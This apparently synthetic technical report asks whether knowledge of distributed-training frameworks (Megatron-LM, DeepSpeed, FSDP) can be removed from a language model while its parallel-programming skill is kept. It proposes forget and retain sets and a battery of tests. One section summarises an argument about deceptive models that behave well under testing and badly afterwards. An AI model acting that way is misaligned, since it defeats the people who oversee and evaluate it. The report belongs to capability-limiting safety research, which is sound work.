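# Removing distributed-training knowledge from a language model while keeping its parallel-programming skill

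## Training frameworks, parallel programming and the reasons to separate them

Distributed training is the practice of training one neural network on many processors at once. Practically every large language model is trained this way, using specialised software such as Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and PyTorch FSDP. Parallel programming is an older and broader field that covers writing any program that runs on many processors. Scientists depend on it for weather forecasts, fluid dynamics and molecular simulations. The two overlap a good deal because a training run is itself a parallel program.

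Language models learn both framework knowledge and parallel-programming skill from their training text. In this report, framework knowledge means what a model knows about software for distributed training, including its interfaces, its design and how to tune it. Parallel-programming skill means the general ability to write correct and fast code for many processors. The question is whether developers could build a model that lacks framework knowledge but keeps parallel-programming skill.

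### Why one processor is not enough

Large language models are trained on many graphics processors (GPUs) because training on one would take too long. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) estimates that GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, would take about 288 years to train on a single V100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU.

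Memory is the less obvious reason to split training across GPUs. A parameter, one of the numbers that training adjusts, takes 2 bytes to store for ordinary use. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) calculates that it takes 16 bytes during training in a common setup, the Adam optimizer with mixed precision. Mixed precision uses 16-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic and keeps a 32-bit copy of each parameter to preserve accuracy. The 16 bytes consist of 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient (the direction and size of the next correction), 4 for the 32-bit copy, and 4 for each of the two running averages that Adam keeps. A model with 7.5 billion parameters therefore needs 120 GB, which is more than an 80 GB GPU holds. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same convention.

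The 120 GB excludes activations, the intermediate results that a network stores during the forward pass so that it can compute gradients during the backward pass. Rajbhandari and colleagues put these at about 60 GB for a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, given a batch of 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens. Recomputing most of them when needed reduces this to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation.

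Engineers divide the load in several ways, which they usually combine. In data parallelism, every processor holds a complete copy of the model and works through its own share of the batch. The processors then average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. This saves time but doesn't reduce the memory each processor needs to hold the model.

Sharding removes the duplication by having each processor store only a part of the optimizer state, the gradients or the parameters, and fetch the rest from the others when it needs them. Rajbhandari and colleagues proposed three stages of sharding, called ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer). The table shows their figures for 7.5 billion parameters on 64 processors, excluding activations, and the matching FSDP settings from *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models.

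| What the processors shard | Memory per processor | Numbers moved per step, per parameter | ZeRO stage | FSDP setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 GB | 2 | none | NO_SHARD |
| Optimizer state | 31.4 GB | 2 | 1 | none listed |
| Optimizer state and gradients | 16.6 GB | 2 | 2 | SHARD_GRAD_OP |
| Optimizer state, gradients and parameters | 1.9 GB | 3 | 3 | FULL_SHARD |

In the last row, memory falls by a factor of 64, while communication rises by only 50%. By the same arithmetic, a trillion-parameter model, which needs 16 TB of memory, fits on 1,024 processors at about 16 GB each.

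Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer so that several processors compute one layer together. The processors have to exchange results within every layer, so this works well only over fast links. Pipeline parallelism gives each processor a run of consecutive layers and passes small pieces of the batch (microbatches) from one processor to the next. It requires less communication, but processors stand idle while the pipeline fills and drains. Narayanan and colleagues give the idle time as (p − 1)/m of the ideal computing time, where p is the number of stages and m the number of microbatches. With eight stages, the idle time is seven eighths of the ideal computing time for eight microbatches and about 11 per cent for 64.

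### What the three frameworks provide

Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues introduced NVIDIA's Megatron-LM in *Megatron-LM* (2019) for tensor parallelism, which they combined with data parallelism. By 2021, Narayanan and colleagues had added pipeline parallelism. Microsoft's DeepSpeed implements ZeRO and also offers pipeline parallelism. The two frameworks complement each other, and the builders of BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, used both. According to *BLOOM* (2022), Megatron-LM supplied the model code, tensor parallelism and data loading, while DeepSpeed supplied ZeRO and pipeline parallelism.

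FSDP (Fully Sharded Data Parallel) is a component of PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2023) describe how it works in *PyTorch FSDP* and credit ZeRO as the motivation. FSDP groups the layers into units. Just before a processor computes a unit, it collects that unit's missing parameters from its peers, and it discards them after the computation. On the backward pass it collects them again, and afterwards the processors sum their gradients and each keeps its own part. A processor therefore needs room for at most its permanent share plus the largest single unit. FSDP does not provide tensor or pipeline parallelism, so engineers add those from elsewhere.

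Choosing among these options takes experience. *TorchTitan* (2024), which presents a PyTorch system for pretraining, treats FSDP alone as often sufficient up to about 512 GPUs. Beyond that, other forms of parallelism become worth adding because the delay of each group communication grows with the number of processors. Tensor parallelism usually spans at most eight GPUs because it depends on the fast links inside one server. Narayanan and colleagues found that a poor mix of tensor and pipeline parallelism lowered throughput by up to a factor of two, and that the right microbatch size could raise it by 15 per cent.

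Experts have disagreed about the answers, too. In 2019 Rajbhandari and colleagues tried Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism on a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, got less than 5 per cent of the hardware's peak speed, and presented ZeRO as a better way to train very large models. Two years later Narayanan and colleagues kept tensor parallelism inside each server, used pipeline parallelism between servers, and reported beating full ZeRO sharding by 70 per cent on models of 175 and 530 billion parameters. Each team was promoting its own system, so neither comparison is neutral. Still, the disagreement shows that part of framework knowledge, which we can call layout know-how, is empirical. People learned which division of the work suits which machine by running experiments.

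### The same operations in scientific computing

High-performance computing is the use of large clusters for heavy calculation, traditionally simulation. Its programmers rely on a few standard tools. MPI, the Message Passing Interface, connects processes with separate memory, often on different machines. OpenMP lets a programmer mark a loop in C, C++ or Fortran so that several threads on one machine share the work. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. A big simulation may well use all three.

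MPI is much older than any training framework. The MPI Forum, which maintains the standard, dates version 1.0 to June 1994 in *MPI: A Message-Passing Interface Standard* (1995), a quarter of a century before ZeRO and Megatron-LM. The Forum's current version, 5.0, covers messages between pairs of processes, file access, process management and much else. Its chapter on collective operations, the communication steps in which a whole group of processors takes part, is especially relevant here.

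Amer, Karim and colleagues (2026) explain the main collective operations in *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models*, using four processors that each start with a list of four numbers. In a reduce-scatter, the processors add the lists position by position and divide up the result, so the first processor ends with the sum of the four first entries, the second with the sum of the four second entries, and so on. In an all-gather, every processor sends its piece to all the others, so each ends with the whole list. A reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather is an all-reduce, which leaves every processor with all the sums. If N processors perform an all-reduce by passing data around a ring, each sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of its list, which approaches but never exceeds twice that size as N grows.

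The frameworks run on these operations. Plain data parallelism averages gradients with an all-reduce. ZeRO splits the all-reduce into a reduce-scatter, after which each processor keeps only its share, and an all-gather. The first two stages in the table therefore need no more communication than plain data parallelism. Full sharding needs one more all-gather per step, which accounts for the third unit.

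Physicists use the same calls for other purposes. To check whether a solver has converged, for example, each processor measures the error on its own piece of the grid and an all-reduce adds up the errors. The MPI function for this is MPI_Allreduce (MPI Forum, *Collective Communication C Bindings*), and the equivalent in NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collectives between GPUs, is ncclAllReduce. NVIDIA deliberately modelled NCCL's interface on MPI's. Its *NCCL Developer Guide* says that the interface closely follows MPI's, that neural network training uses all-reduce heavily, and that anyone who knows MPI will find NCCL natural to use. The differences NVIDIA lists are small. For instance, NCCL has no message tags, and a receiver must always name its sender.

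One of the guide's sample programs mixes the two. It starts its processes with MPI, uses an MPI all-gather to work out which of them share a machine, distributes an identifier with an MPI broadcast, and then sums an array across GPUs with NCCL. It contains no neural network. Anyone attempting removal has to decide beforehand whether such a program belongs to the knowledge to be removed or to the skill to be kept.

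### Why anyone would want the separation

Beren Millidge made an early case for taking machine-learning text out of training data in *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*. He worries about deceptive models, which would behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Such a model would need to know that it is a model in training, how training works, what its overseers look for, how deployment differs from a test, and which methods could expose its internal reasoning. Millidge thinks a model could almost certainly not work all this out from scratch, so he proposes leaving out the text that teaches it. The crudest version would drop the main AI safety research forums and the machine-learning papers on the preprint server arXiv, which he guesses would remove about 80 per cent of that text.

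He also answers some objections. If developers want a model to help with safety research, they can first check that the filtered model is safe and then teach it the subject by further training. He expects any loss of general ability to be small because the removed text is a tiny share of the training data, though he is less sure about machine-learning papers than about forum posts. If the model still learns some of the knowledge, he argues that partial ignorance gives some protection for little effort.

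The argument gives only weak support for removing framework knowledge. A model that knows how to shard an optimizer knows something about how models like it are trained, but very little about when someone is testing it. Millidge's guess of 80 per cent does not apply here either, because knowledge of the frameworks also appears in code repositories, manuals and bug reports, which his two cuts would mostly miss.

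A stronger reason for the separation is to limit what a model can build. Suppose a laboratory wants to give scientists an assistant that can write a climate simulation for a thousand GPUs, but does not want it to help anyone train a more capable successor. Both jobs require parallel code, so withholding all parallel programming would make the assistant unfit for its purpose. Withholding only framework knowledge might leave it useful for science but poor at setting up large training runs. Even if this worked perfectly, it would not be a complete barrier, because a successor also needs data, a design and a training recipe, and people can supply the missing engineering themselves. A realistic goal is to make the assistant's help with training a successor slower and worse.

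One objection to all of this is that the software is public and the ideas in it are ordinary engineering. Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and FSDP are indeed all open source. The second claim also has good support, the best of it from Shoeybi and colleagues, who stress that their method needs no new compiler, only a few communication steps added to an existing PyTorch program.

One block of the network multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies the nonlinear function GeLU to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix B. If two processors split A by rows, each holds only part of every sum. GeLU of a sum is not the sum of the GeLUs, so the processors must communicate before applying it. If they split A by columns instead, each gets complete entries for half of the columns and can apply GeLU on its own. Splitting B by rows then lets each processor multiply the entries it already has,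 and a single all-reduce at the end adds the two results. Anyone who has multiplied matrices in blocks under MPI could work out this scheme in an afternoon, and a language model with good parallel-programming skill might too.

I find the objection convincing for the basic mechanisms but much less so for knowledge of how to lay out training across GPUs. The 512-GPU threshold and the 70 per cent advantage came from experiments and were not derived from first principles. But the resulting advice (tensor parallelism within a server, pipeline parallelism between servers) fits in one sentence, and a model that can read documentation while it works may not need to remember it.

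### Ways to remove knowledge, and the missing experiment

Filtering means taking unwanted text out of the data before a model trains on it. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Relearning is the return of that knowledge when somebody fine-tunes the treated model (trains it a little further on new text).

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which researchers remove framework knowledge from a language model and then measure its parallel-programming skill. A narrow literature search in October 2026 found none, but it could easily have missed work published under an unexpected title or done inside a company. Unlearning research can use the frameworks as tools, as when *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a toolkit for comparing unlearning methods, supports DeepSpeed's full sharding so that researchers can run unlearning on models of eight billion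 parameters and more. The available evidence comes from related cases, chiefly code models that unlearned particular libraries, language models whose developers filtered medical or biological text out of the training data, and models that keep specialist code knowledge in removable parts.

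## Deciding what counts as distributed-training knowledge

Anyone who wants to remove framework knowledge first needs a list of what to remove. "Everything about Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and FSDP" is too vague, because a model could lose one kind of knowledge about a framework and keep the others. For example, it could lose the spelling of an FSDP option but still know why sharding saves memory and whether FSDP suits a particular cluster.

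### Three layers on a shared base

Framework knowledge has three layers: interfaces, design ideas and layout know-how.

Interfaces are a particular framework's function names, configuration keys, launch commands and error messages, along with the bugs of particular versions. Xu, Ma and colleagues, who develop Tevatron, a toolkit for training search models, describe a typical bug in *Tevatron Meets Megatron* (2026). DeepSpeed's second ZeRO stage failed in their setup because of a fault in how it accumulated gradients in CPU memory. One code change had introduced the fault and a later one fixed it. Nobody could work out which versions of DeepSpeed have the fault just from knowing parallel computing.

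Design ideas are the methods behind the frameworks, such as sharding the optimizer state, splitting a layer's matrices between processors, scheduling a pipeline and recomputing activations. An engineer can explain them without naming a framework.

Layout know-how consists mostly of measurements of training runs and the rules of thumb that people have drawn from them.

Distributed training rests on knowledge it shares with scientific computing: collective operations, the topology of the network (which processors have fast links to which) and the time it takes to send data. Machine learning borrowed directly from this knowledge, which includes ring all-reduce. According to *Scalable Distributed DNN Training using TensorFlow and CUDA-Aware MPI* (2018), Baidu built its ring all-reduce for TensorFlow, Google's neural-network library, out of ordinary MPI send and receive calls. Engineers at Uber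 then adopted Baidu's code for Horovod, a package for data-parallel training, and later replaced it with NCCL's version, as they describe in their paper *Horovod* (2018).

### A rule for sorting

For most items, the test is whether a programmer who writes weather or fluid-dynamics simulations, which solve physical equations on a grid, would need them. Items this programmer needs stay out of the forget set. The test doesn't count forecasters who train neural networks on past weather, because some of them may well need the distributed-training frameworks, and counting these forecasters would empty the forget set.

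An item goes into the retain set if a simulation programmer needs it, and into the forget set if not. Some items are disputed because the programmer needs the general method but not its application to neural networks.

| Item | Kind of knowledge | Would a simulation programmer need it? | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed's configuration key for the ZeRO stage | Interface | No | Forget set |
| An FSDP wrapping policy, which groups layers into units | Interface | No | Forget set |
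| A DeepSpeed bug in certain versions | Interface | No | Forget set |
| The fastest layout for an 8-billion-parameter model on eight H200 GPUs | Layout know-how | No | Forget set |
| Sharding the optimizer state | Design idea | Partly: simulations also spread large arrays over processors | Disputed band |
| Tensor parallelism | Design idea | Partly: it is a form of block-distributed matrix multiplication | Disputed band |
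| Scheduling microbatches through a pipeline | Design idea | Partly: some solvers also work in stages | Disputed band |
| Activation recomputation | Design idea | Partly: adjoint codes use the same method | Disputed band |
| Block-distributed matrix multiplication | Numerical method | Yes | Retain set |
| Recomputation in adjoint codes | Numerical method | Yes | Retain set |
| Ring all-reduce | Shared base | Yes | Retain set |
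| Debugging an NCCL program that hangs | Shared base | Yes, on GPU clusters | Retain set |
| Estimating how long an all-gather takes | Shared base | Yes | Retain set |

NCCL belongs in the retain set because fluid dynamics on GPUs uses it too, although many people meet it only through neural networks. *A pencil-distributed finite-difference solver for extreme-scale calculations of turbulent wall flows* (Diez, Peeters and Costa, 2025) describes work on CaNS, a turbulent-flow code run on up to 1,024 GPUs. Each GPU holds part of a three-dimensional grid. The original solver repeatedly reshuffles the whole grid through an all-to-all collective, so that each GPU gets complete lines of points in one direction and can apply a Fourier transform to them. CaNS uses the cuDecomp library, which tests different ways to divide the grid and different communication libraries, including NCCL, and picks the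 fastest combination.

The best way to divide the grid also changes with scale. Cutting it in one direction, into slabs, suits smaller systems. On large problems the slabs become too thin to divide further, so programmers cut in two directions and get long blocks called pencils. A simulation programmer therefore has to know how to measure and tune a layout. That method belongs in the retain set, and only the findings about training runs belong in the forget set.

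The two rows on recomputation are closer still. An adjoint code runs a simulation, then works backwards through it to find how the result depends on each input. It needs the intermediate states in reverse order, but there are usually too many to store, so programmers save some of them, called checkpoints, and recompute the rest. In *Profiling checkpointing schedules in adjoint ST-AD*, Hascoët, Bouchot and colleagues (2024) built a tool that looks for good places to put checkpoints and tested it on MITgcm, a model of the ocean and atmosphere.

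Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, applied the same trade to neural networks. They divided a network of n layers into √n segments, stored only each segment's output, and recomputed the results within a segment when the backward pass reached it. This requires one extra forward pass, but memory grows with about 2√n instead of n, so a 100-layer network needs room for about 20 layers' results. On a 1,000-layer network, memory fell from 48 GB to 7 GB. Chen and colleagues note that the idea was already known as checkpointing in the literature on automatic differentiation, the technique behind adjoint codes. A model with knowledge of adjoint checkpointing would therefore lack little more than the machine-learning name for the method.

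### What layout know-how is worth

Xu and colleagues also measured how much a good layout saves. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reranker (a model that re-scores search results) on one server with eight H200 GPUs, using FSDP for some runs and Megatron-Core, the core library of Megatron-LM, for others. They first gave each framework its recommended settings, then gave both the same degree of data parallelism and had both recompute activations.

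| Comparison | Framework and layout | Recomputation | One epoch | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | Megatron, 2-way tensor and 4-way data parallelism | No | 8 h 55 min | 106 GiB |
| Recommended settings | FSDP, 8-way data parallelism | Yes | 11 h 22 min | 51 GiB |
| Matched settings | Megatron, 8-way data parallelism | Yes | 10 h 36 min | 106 GiB |
| Matched settings | FSDP, 8-way data parallelism | Yes | 11 h 00 min | 49 GiB |

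Megatron finished an epoch, or one pass through the training data, 22 per cent sooner than FSDP with the recommended settings but only about 4 per cent sooner with the matched ones. The 4 per cent may be noise, because Xu and colleagues elsewhere report about 11.6 hours for what appears to be the same FSDP setting. They attribute most of the 22 per cent to a layout that needed less communication and no recomputation. This choice of settings saved nearly two and a half hours for this model on this server. A forget set that covered only the claim "Megatron is faster than FSDP" would leave the useful knowledge of which settings to choose in the model.

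Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues (2023) searched more widely and found bigger differences. In *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training*, they tried every combination of several settings for Llama models on A100 GPUs. They scored each combination by utilisation, the share of the hardware's peak arithmetic speed used for the model's own computation. For a 13-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, the best combination reached 70.6 per cent and the worst 25.7 per cent, and many others ran out of memory. Some of the spread came from faster code for individual operations. Among runs with the same attention and normalisation code, the best reached 55.5 per cent, still more than twice the worst.

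Hagemann and colleagues' advice partly contradicted that of Narayanan and colleagues, who two years earlier had favoured an even split between tensor and pipeline parallelism, up to the number of GPUs in a server. For a 65-billion-parameter model, Hagemann and colleagues got better results from 2-way tensor and 8-way pipeline parallelism than from 4-way of each. They attribute the difference to newer attention and normalisation code. They also recommend running a small benchmark before applying their rules to another system.

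The findings have kept changing since. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scaling of LLM Training with Flexible Context Parallelism*, regrouped processors during training to suit the lengths of the texts, and report up to 1.46 times the average throughput of Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed on 64 of Huawei's Ascend processors. On the same family of chips, *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) reports that PyTorch's all-gathers ran at 102 GB/s when a group of processors lined up with the hardware's links and at 51 GB/s when it did not. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports that its lead over one version of FSDP grew from 1.25 times at 256 GPUs to 1.55 times at 1,024 for the same model. These are developers' tests of their own systems, and the throughput comparisons in *HyperParallel-FSDP* rest on single runs, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But they show that a layout rule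 means little unless it specifies a date and a machine.

Removing layout know-how is less valuable because some of what a model has memorised will be out of date by the time anyone uses it. Measuring again is also fairly quick for someone who already has the cluster. Hagemann and colleagues ran each combination of settings for ten training steps, which took about four to twelve minutes for the 13-billion-parameter model. A model without any memorised settings could still advise its user to run such a search.

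### The case that the layers can be separated

The best argument for separating distributed-training knowledge from parallel-programming skill is that much framework knowledge is arbitrary. DeepSpeed's developers could have given a configuration key any name, so a model can't infer the name without having seen it. Since knowing the name doesn't help a programmer write MPI code, removing it should not harm parallel-programming skill, at least in principle.

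Measured settings are arbitrary in a weaker sense. The best layout in 2023 depended on which attention code existed at the time, which no textbook on parallel computing could have supplied. Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme case in *Democratizing AI*, where they trained large models on Frontier, an American supercomputer with AMD GPUs. On a model of 320 billion parameters, one way of arranging a matrix multiplication reached only 6 per cent of the hardware's peak speed, while the other multiplications reached 55 per cent. Switching to a better arrangement cut the computing time from 30.1 to 13.2 seconds. They had to run the code to find this out, and their software now does so automatically by timing each arrangement during the first batch.

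The argument applies almost completely to interfaces and partly to layout know-how. It gives no reason to think that design ideas can be separated from parallel-programming skill.

### The case that they cannot

Singh and colleagues also provide the strongest evidence for the other side, although they only aimed to build a faster training framework, AxoNN. Most of the computation in a language model is multiplying a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights. AxoNN starts from a general algorithm for parallel matrix multiplication by Agarwal and colleagues, which arranges the processors in a three-dimensional grid. Each processor multiplies one block of the inputs by one block of the weights, and an all-reduce along one axis of the grid adds up the partial results.

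Agarwal's version keeps copies of each weight block along another axis. Singh and colleagues saved memory by giving each processor only a slice of the block. An all-gather assembles the block before the multiplication, and a reduce-scatter divides up its gradients afterwards.

Two of the central design ideas in the familiar frameworks are special cases of this numerical algorithm. If the grid extends only along the axis where the weight blocks are sliced, every processor stores a slice of the weights and collects the rest when it needs them, as in FSDP and full ZeRO sharding. If the grid extends along a different axis, and every other layer swaps its rows and columns, the algorithm becomes Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism.

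Other teams made the same connection. *Large Scale Distributed Linear Algebra With Tensor Processing Units* (2021) does general matrix calculations with SUMMA, an algorithm in which each processor holds a rectangular block of every matrix. *An Efficient 2D Method for Training Super-Large Deep Learning Models* (2021) uses SUMMA to split the layers of a language model. *Tesseract* (2021) does the same with a related method that needs less communication between processors. A model that still knew how to use SUMMA for general matrix calculations could probably follow the other two applications.

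Even layout know-how yields in part to calculation. Singh and colleagues predicted the communication time of each layout from the sizes of the matrices and the speeds of the links. In an all-gather around a ring of G processors, for example, each processor has to receive G − 1 pieces, so

time = (G − 1) × size of one piece / bandwidth.

They added similar terms for the other collectives and assumed that rings crossing between the same two machines share the link, so two rings each get half the bandwidth. To check the predictions, they timed every possible layout for a 20-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs and a 40-billion-parameter model on 64. Nine of the ten layouts the formula ranked highest were among the ten fastest in practice. On Frontier, the three-dimensional algorithm with the best of the top ten layouts beat a conventional layout (tensor parallelism within a server, sharded data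 parallelism between servers) by 13 to 45 per cent.

The formula still depends on measurement. Singh and colleagues had to measure the bandwidths inside a server beforehand, and they tested the leading candidates to choose a winner. The formula also leaves out computing time, so it could not have revealed the slow multiplication on Frontier. It does provide a shortlist, and everything in it comes from the shared base.

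A model that keeps the general methods might still fail to reinvent ZeRO, because knowing a method doesn't guarantee seeing where it applies. Chen and colleagues remark that the link between activation recomputation and adjoint checkpointing was not widely known in 2016. Singh and colleagues warn that SUMMA and other classical algorithms cause serious communication bottlenecks when used to train very large models, and they had to modify Agarwal's algorithm before they could use it. This gives less protection than it seems to, however, because a user who has read a one-paragraph summary of ZeRO can supply the missing hint.

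The arguments for and against separation hardly conflict, because they mostly apply to different kinds of knowledge. Knowledge of interfaces can probably be removed without much damage to parallel-programming skill, but design ideas probably can't. Layout know-how falls in between, because the model has to keep the method for finding a layout even if it loses the recorded results.

### A specification

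An experiment could start from the following division.

- The forget set contains the interfaces of software for distributed training, including names, configuration keys, launch commands, error messages and version-specific bugs. It also contains measured results and rules of thumb about laying out training runs, each with its hardware and date.
- The retain set contains MPI, OpenMP, CUDA and NCCL, collective operations and their algorithms, network topology, communication cost, block-distributed matrix multiplication, the division of simulation grids, checkpointing in adjoint codes, and the general method of measuring and tuning a parallel program.
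- The disputed band contains the design ideas in their machine-learning form: sharding of optimizer state, gradients and parameters, tensor parallelism, pipeline schedules and activation recomputation.

The forget set should include lesser-known frameworks as well as the best-known ones. *Canzona* (2026) describes Megatron and PyTorch FSDP as the two dominant frameworks, but a model that forgot only those and DeepSpeed could still set up a training run with AxoNN. In the retain set, the skills closest to distributed training are NCCL, block-distributed matrix multiplication and adjoint checkpointing, so damage from unlearning should appear there first.

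The specification classifies facts, but few documents contain only one kind. For example, the paper by Narayanan and colleagues explains how a pipeline works and reports which settings ran fastest. The explanation belongs to the disputed band, and the results on settings belong to the forget set.

Developers have to decide whether the disputed band belongs in the forget set or the retain set before they build any tests, because the decision changes what counts as success. If they add it to the forget set, a model that can still explain why sharding saves memory has failed. They would also be trying to remove ideas that the model can partly rebuild from the retain set, which could damage its knowledge of matrix multiplication and adjoint codes. If they add the band to the retain set, the model is allowed to explain ZeRO in full, and they can claim to have removed only names and settings.

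A better default is to keep the band out of both sets during removal and test it separately. A drop in the model's scores on the band would then show that the removal had affected ideas as well as interfaces. A developer who cares more about slowing work on a successor than about helping scientists could reasonably remove the band too, but should expect the model to lose some parallel-programming skill.

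## Measuring what the model knows and what it can still do

A removal experiment needs two scores, one for the framework knowledge that should disappear and one for the parallel-programming skill that should stay. A low knowledge score alone doesn't show that the removal was selective, because a model that has lost its programming ability would also fail questions about DeepSpeed. The skill score alone can't show whether anything was removed, since an untreated model also writes good MPI code.

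### Four tests of framework knowledge

The forget set needs several tests, from recalling a name to setting up a real training job. The later tests are closer to what a developer worries about, but they take more resources to run. Failures are also harder to interpret because these tests require general skill as well as framework knowledge.

The simplest test is a recall question, such as "Which FSDP setting shards the optimizer state and gradients but not the parameters?" The answer is SHARD_GRAD_OP. The model should write the answer rather than pick it from a list, because a model that doesn't know the setting can guess what it does from its name.

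Recall questions about layout are trickier because a model can sometimes work out the answer instead of recalling it. Amer and colleagues tested two layouts on eight processors and found that one reached 63.7 per cent of the hardware's peak speed and the other 14.8 per cent. The slower one split every layer four ways and every text two ways, and both splits require a lot of communication. A model that can estimate how much communication each layout requires could pick the faster one without any knowledge of the frameworks.

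A result from *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) makes a better question. A language-model agent searched for the fastest way to train Llama-3.1-8B on 16 A100 GPUs, with 15 attempts per framework. The best layout for TorchTitan combined 4-way data and 4-way pipeline parallelism and took 1.50 seconds per training step. The best for Megatron-LM combined 4-way tensor and 4-way pipeline parallelism and took 0.44 seconds, while TorchTitan's best layout took 1.3 seconds in Megatron-LM. Both frameworks trained the same neural network on the same GPUs, so one can't work out from general principles which layout suits which framework.

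Even untreated models have large gaps in their knowledge of layouts. In *ATTUNE*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that Amazon uses to speed up training runs, guided by a catalogue of lessons from earlier runs. When they questioned the underlying model without the catalogue, its answers matched 19 of 106 lessons fully and 59 in part. For about a quarter of the lessons, its answer contradicted their measurements. If a treated model fails such a question, that is evidence of removal only if the model could answer it before treatment.

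The second test is code completion. *CommBench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 101 GPU communication tasks, has a good format for it. The model receives a source file with a gap, may edit only the gap, and never sees the reference solution. A test of framework knowledge could use a PyTorch script that trains a one-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, with a gap for the code that uses FSDP to shard the parameters, gradients and optimizer state. At 16 bytes per parameter, each GPU should then hold about 4 GB of this data, compared with 16 GB without sharding.

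The scorer has to measure that memory, because a script that skips the sharding still runs and computes the right losses. Programmers often forget such checks. *InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) collected 36 real changes to Megatron-LM and two other AI systems. Of these, 15 were meant to save time, memory or communication, but the developers' own tests checked for the saving in only two of those.

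In the third test, the model diagnoses a broken configuration. Fan and colleagues describe a fault that would make a good sample. A team adds the flag `--grad-reduce-in-bf16` to speed up communication between GPUs. The job runs, but its gradients are less accurate than 16-bit transfers alone would explain, because the flag also turns off the accumulation of gradients in 32-bit numbers. The flag's name doesn't indicate this, so a model needs to have seen the flag before or to read the source code.

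Studies of bugs could supply more cases. Yu (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, examined 308 resolved bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, and lists misused interfaces and configuration errors among the main causes. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025) links symptoms to causes and fixes for 849 issues from the same three frameworks, and classes 45.1 per cent of the symptoms as unique to distributed frameworks. The other symptoms would mostly test ordinary debugging. Someone has to check even the "unique" cases against the sorting rule, because an MPI programmer may recognise some of the symptoms, such as processes failing to find each other at start-up.

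The last test is a small training job. For example, the model must train DeepSeek-V2-Lite on eight H200 GPUs at 160,000 tokens per second or more, using Megatron-LM without access to its documentation or source code. The model writes the launch script, and the examiner returns only error messages and the measured speed. *PithTrain* (2026), a paper on a compact training framework, reports 204,300 tokens per second for Megatron-LM and 171,000 for TorchTitan on the same job, so the threshold is somewhat below published speeds.

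Error messages probably reveal little framework knowledge. When Ma and colleagues let DeepSeek-V4-Pro correct its communication code over five rounds, the number of tasks it solved rose from 20 to 42. But it still solved none of the 12 tasks for MSCCL++ and only 4 per cent of the 24 for ThunderKittens, both specialised libraries.

Luck is a bigger problem. Fan and colleagues ran a random search through the settings of one training job, starting from a working recipe. It raised throughput by 33 per cent on average, although two thirds of its launches failed. Evaluators should therefore run a random search on the same test, with the same number of launches, and set the threshold above the speed it reaches.

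The examiner also has to check that a fast job still trains the model correctly. Fan and colleagues reject settings known to alter training and compare the loss at the first step with that of a good run. These two checks accepted all 460 legitimate runs and caught 34 of 43 deliberate faults, but missed all nine that affected only the optimizer's update. *ForgeTrain* (2026) argues that correctness is a property of a whole training run and that no local unit test can establish it. The examiner should therefore run at least some of the passing scripts for much longer.

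Other benchmarks from 2026 have agents do similar work, but each would need changes. *PithTrain* includes 12 questions about a framework's code, four tasks in running and profiling it, and four in adding features. It compares frameworks while keeping the agent fixed, so a removal experiment would need to keep the framework fixed and compare agents instead. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents have 12 hours and four GPUs to train a coding model by reinforcement learning, and they decide how to split the GPUs between generating attempts and training. This task tests much more than framework knowledge.

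Deng and colleagues' tasks, in which agents rewrite the 36 changes, are too hard for most models. Even GPT-6 Sol, the best model they tested, solved only 10 of the 19 Megatron-LM tasks, and a small research model might solve none before treatment. Borrowed instructions also need checking because they can contain answers. For example, the tuning agent in *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* (2026) receives a list of known trade-offs, including the harm from spreading one kind of parallelism across several machines.

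The four tests are most informative together.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fails recall, passes completion | The knowledge is still there, but plain questions no longer bring it out |
| Passes recall, fails completion | The model remembers names but can't use them, perhaps because its programming has suffered |
| Fails recall and completion, passes diagnosis | The model worked out the fault from the log, or the design ideas survive |
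| Fails the first three, passes the job | Trial and error made up for the missing knowledge, so the removal failed in its practical aim |
| Passes the first three, fails the job | The job is too hard for the model in general, which says little about removal |
| Fails all four, keeps its parallel-programming skill | Successful removal, or suppression, which only a relearning test can tell apart |
| Fails all four and loses its parallel-programming skill | General damage |

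### ParEval as the test of parallel programming

ParEval, a benchmark from *Can Large Language Models Write Parallel Code?* (Nichols, Davis and colleagues, 2024), is the natural starting point for the retain set. Its 420 tasks cover 12 types of problem: sorting, scans, dense linear algebra, sparse linear algebra, searching, reductions, histograms, stencils (grid updates), graphs, geometry, Fourier transforms, and applying a function to every element of an array. Each type has five problems, and each problem comes in seven versions. One is serial, and the others use OpenMP, MPI, both together, CUDA, HIP (AMD's counterpart to CUDA) or Kokkos, a C++ library for portable parallel code.

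In one task, the model has to replace every entry of an array with the smallest value up to that point, using Kokkos. The model is given a description, two examples and the first line of the function, and writes the rest. Nichols and colleagues made tasks like this one by varying textbook problems, so that models could not just copy a solution from their training data.

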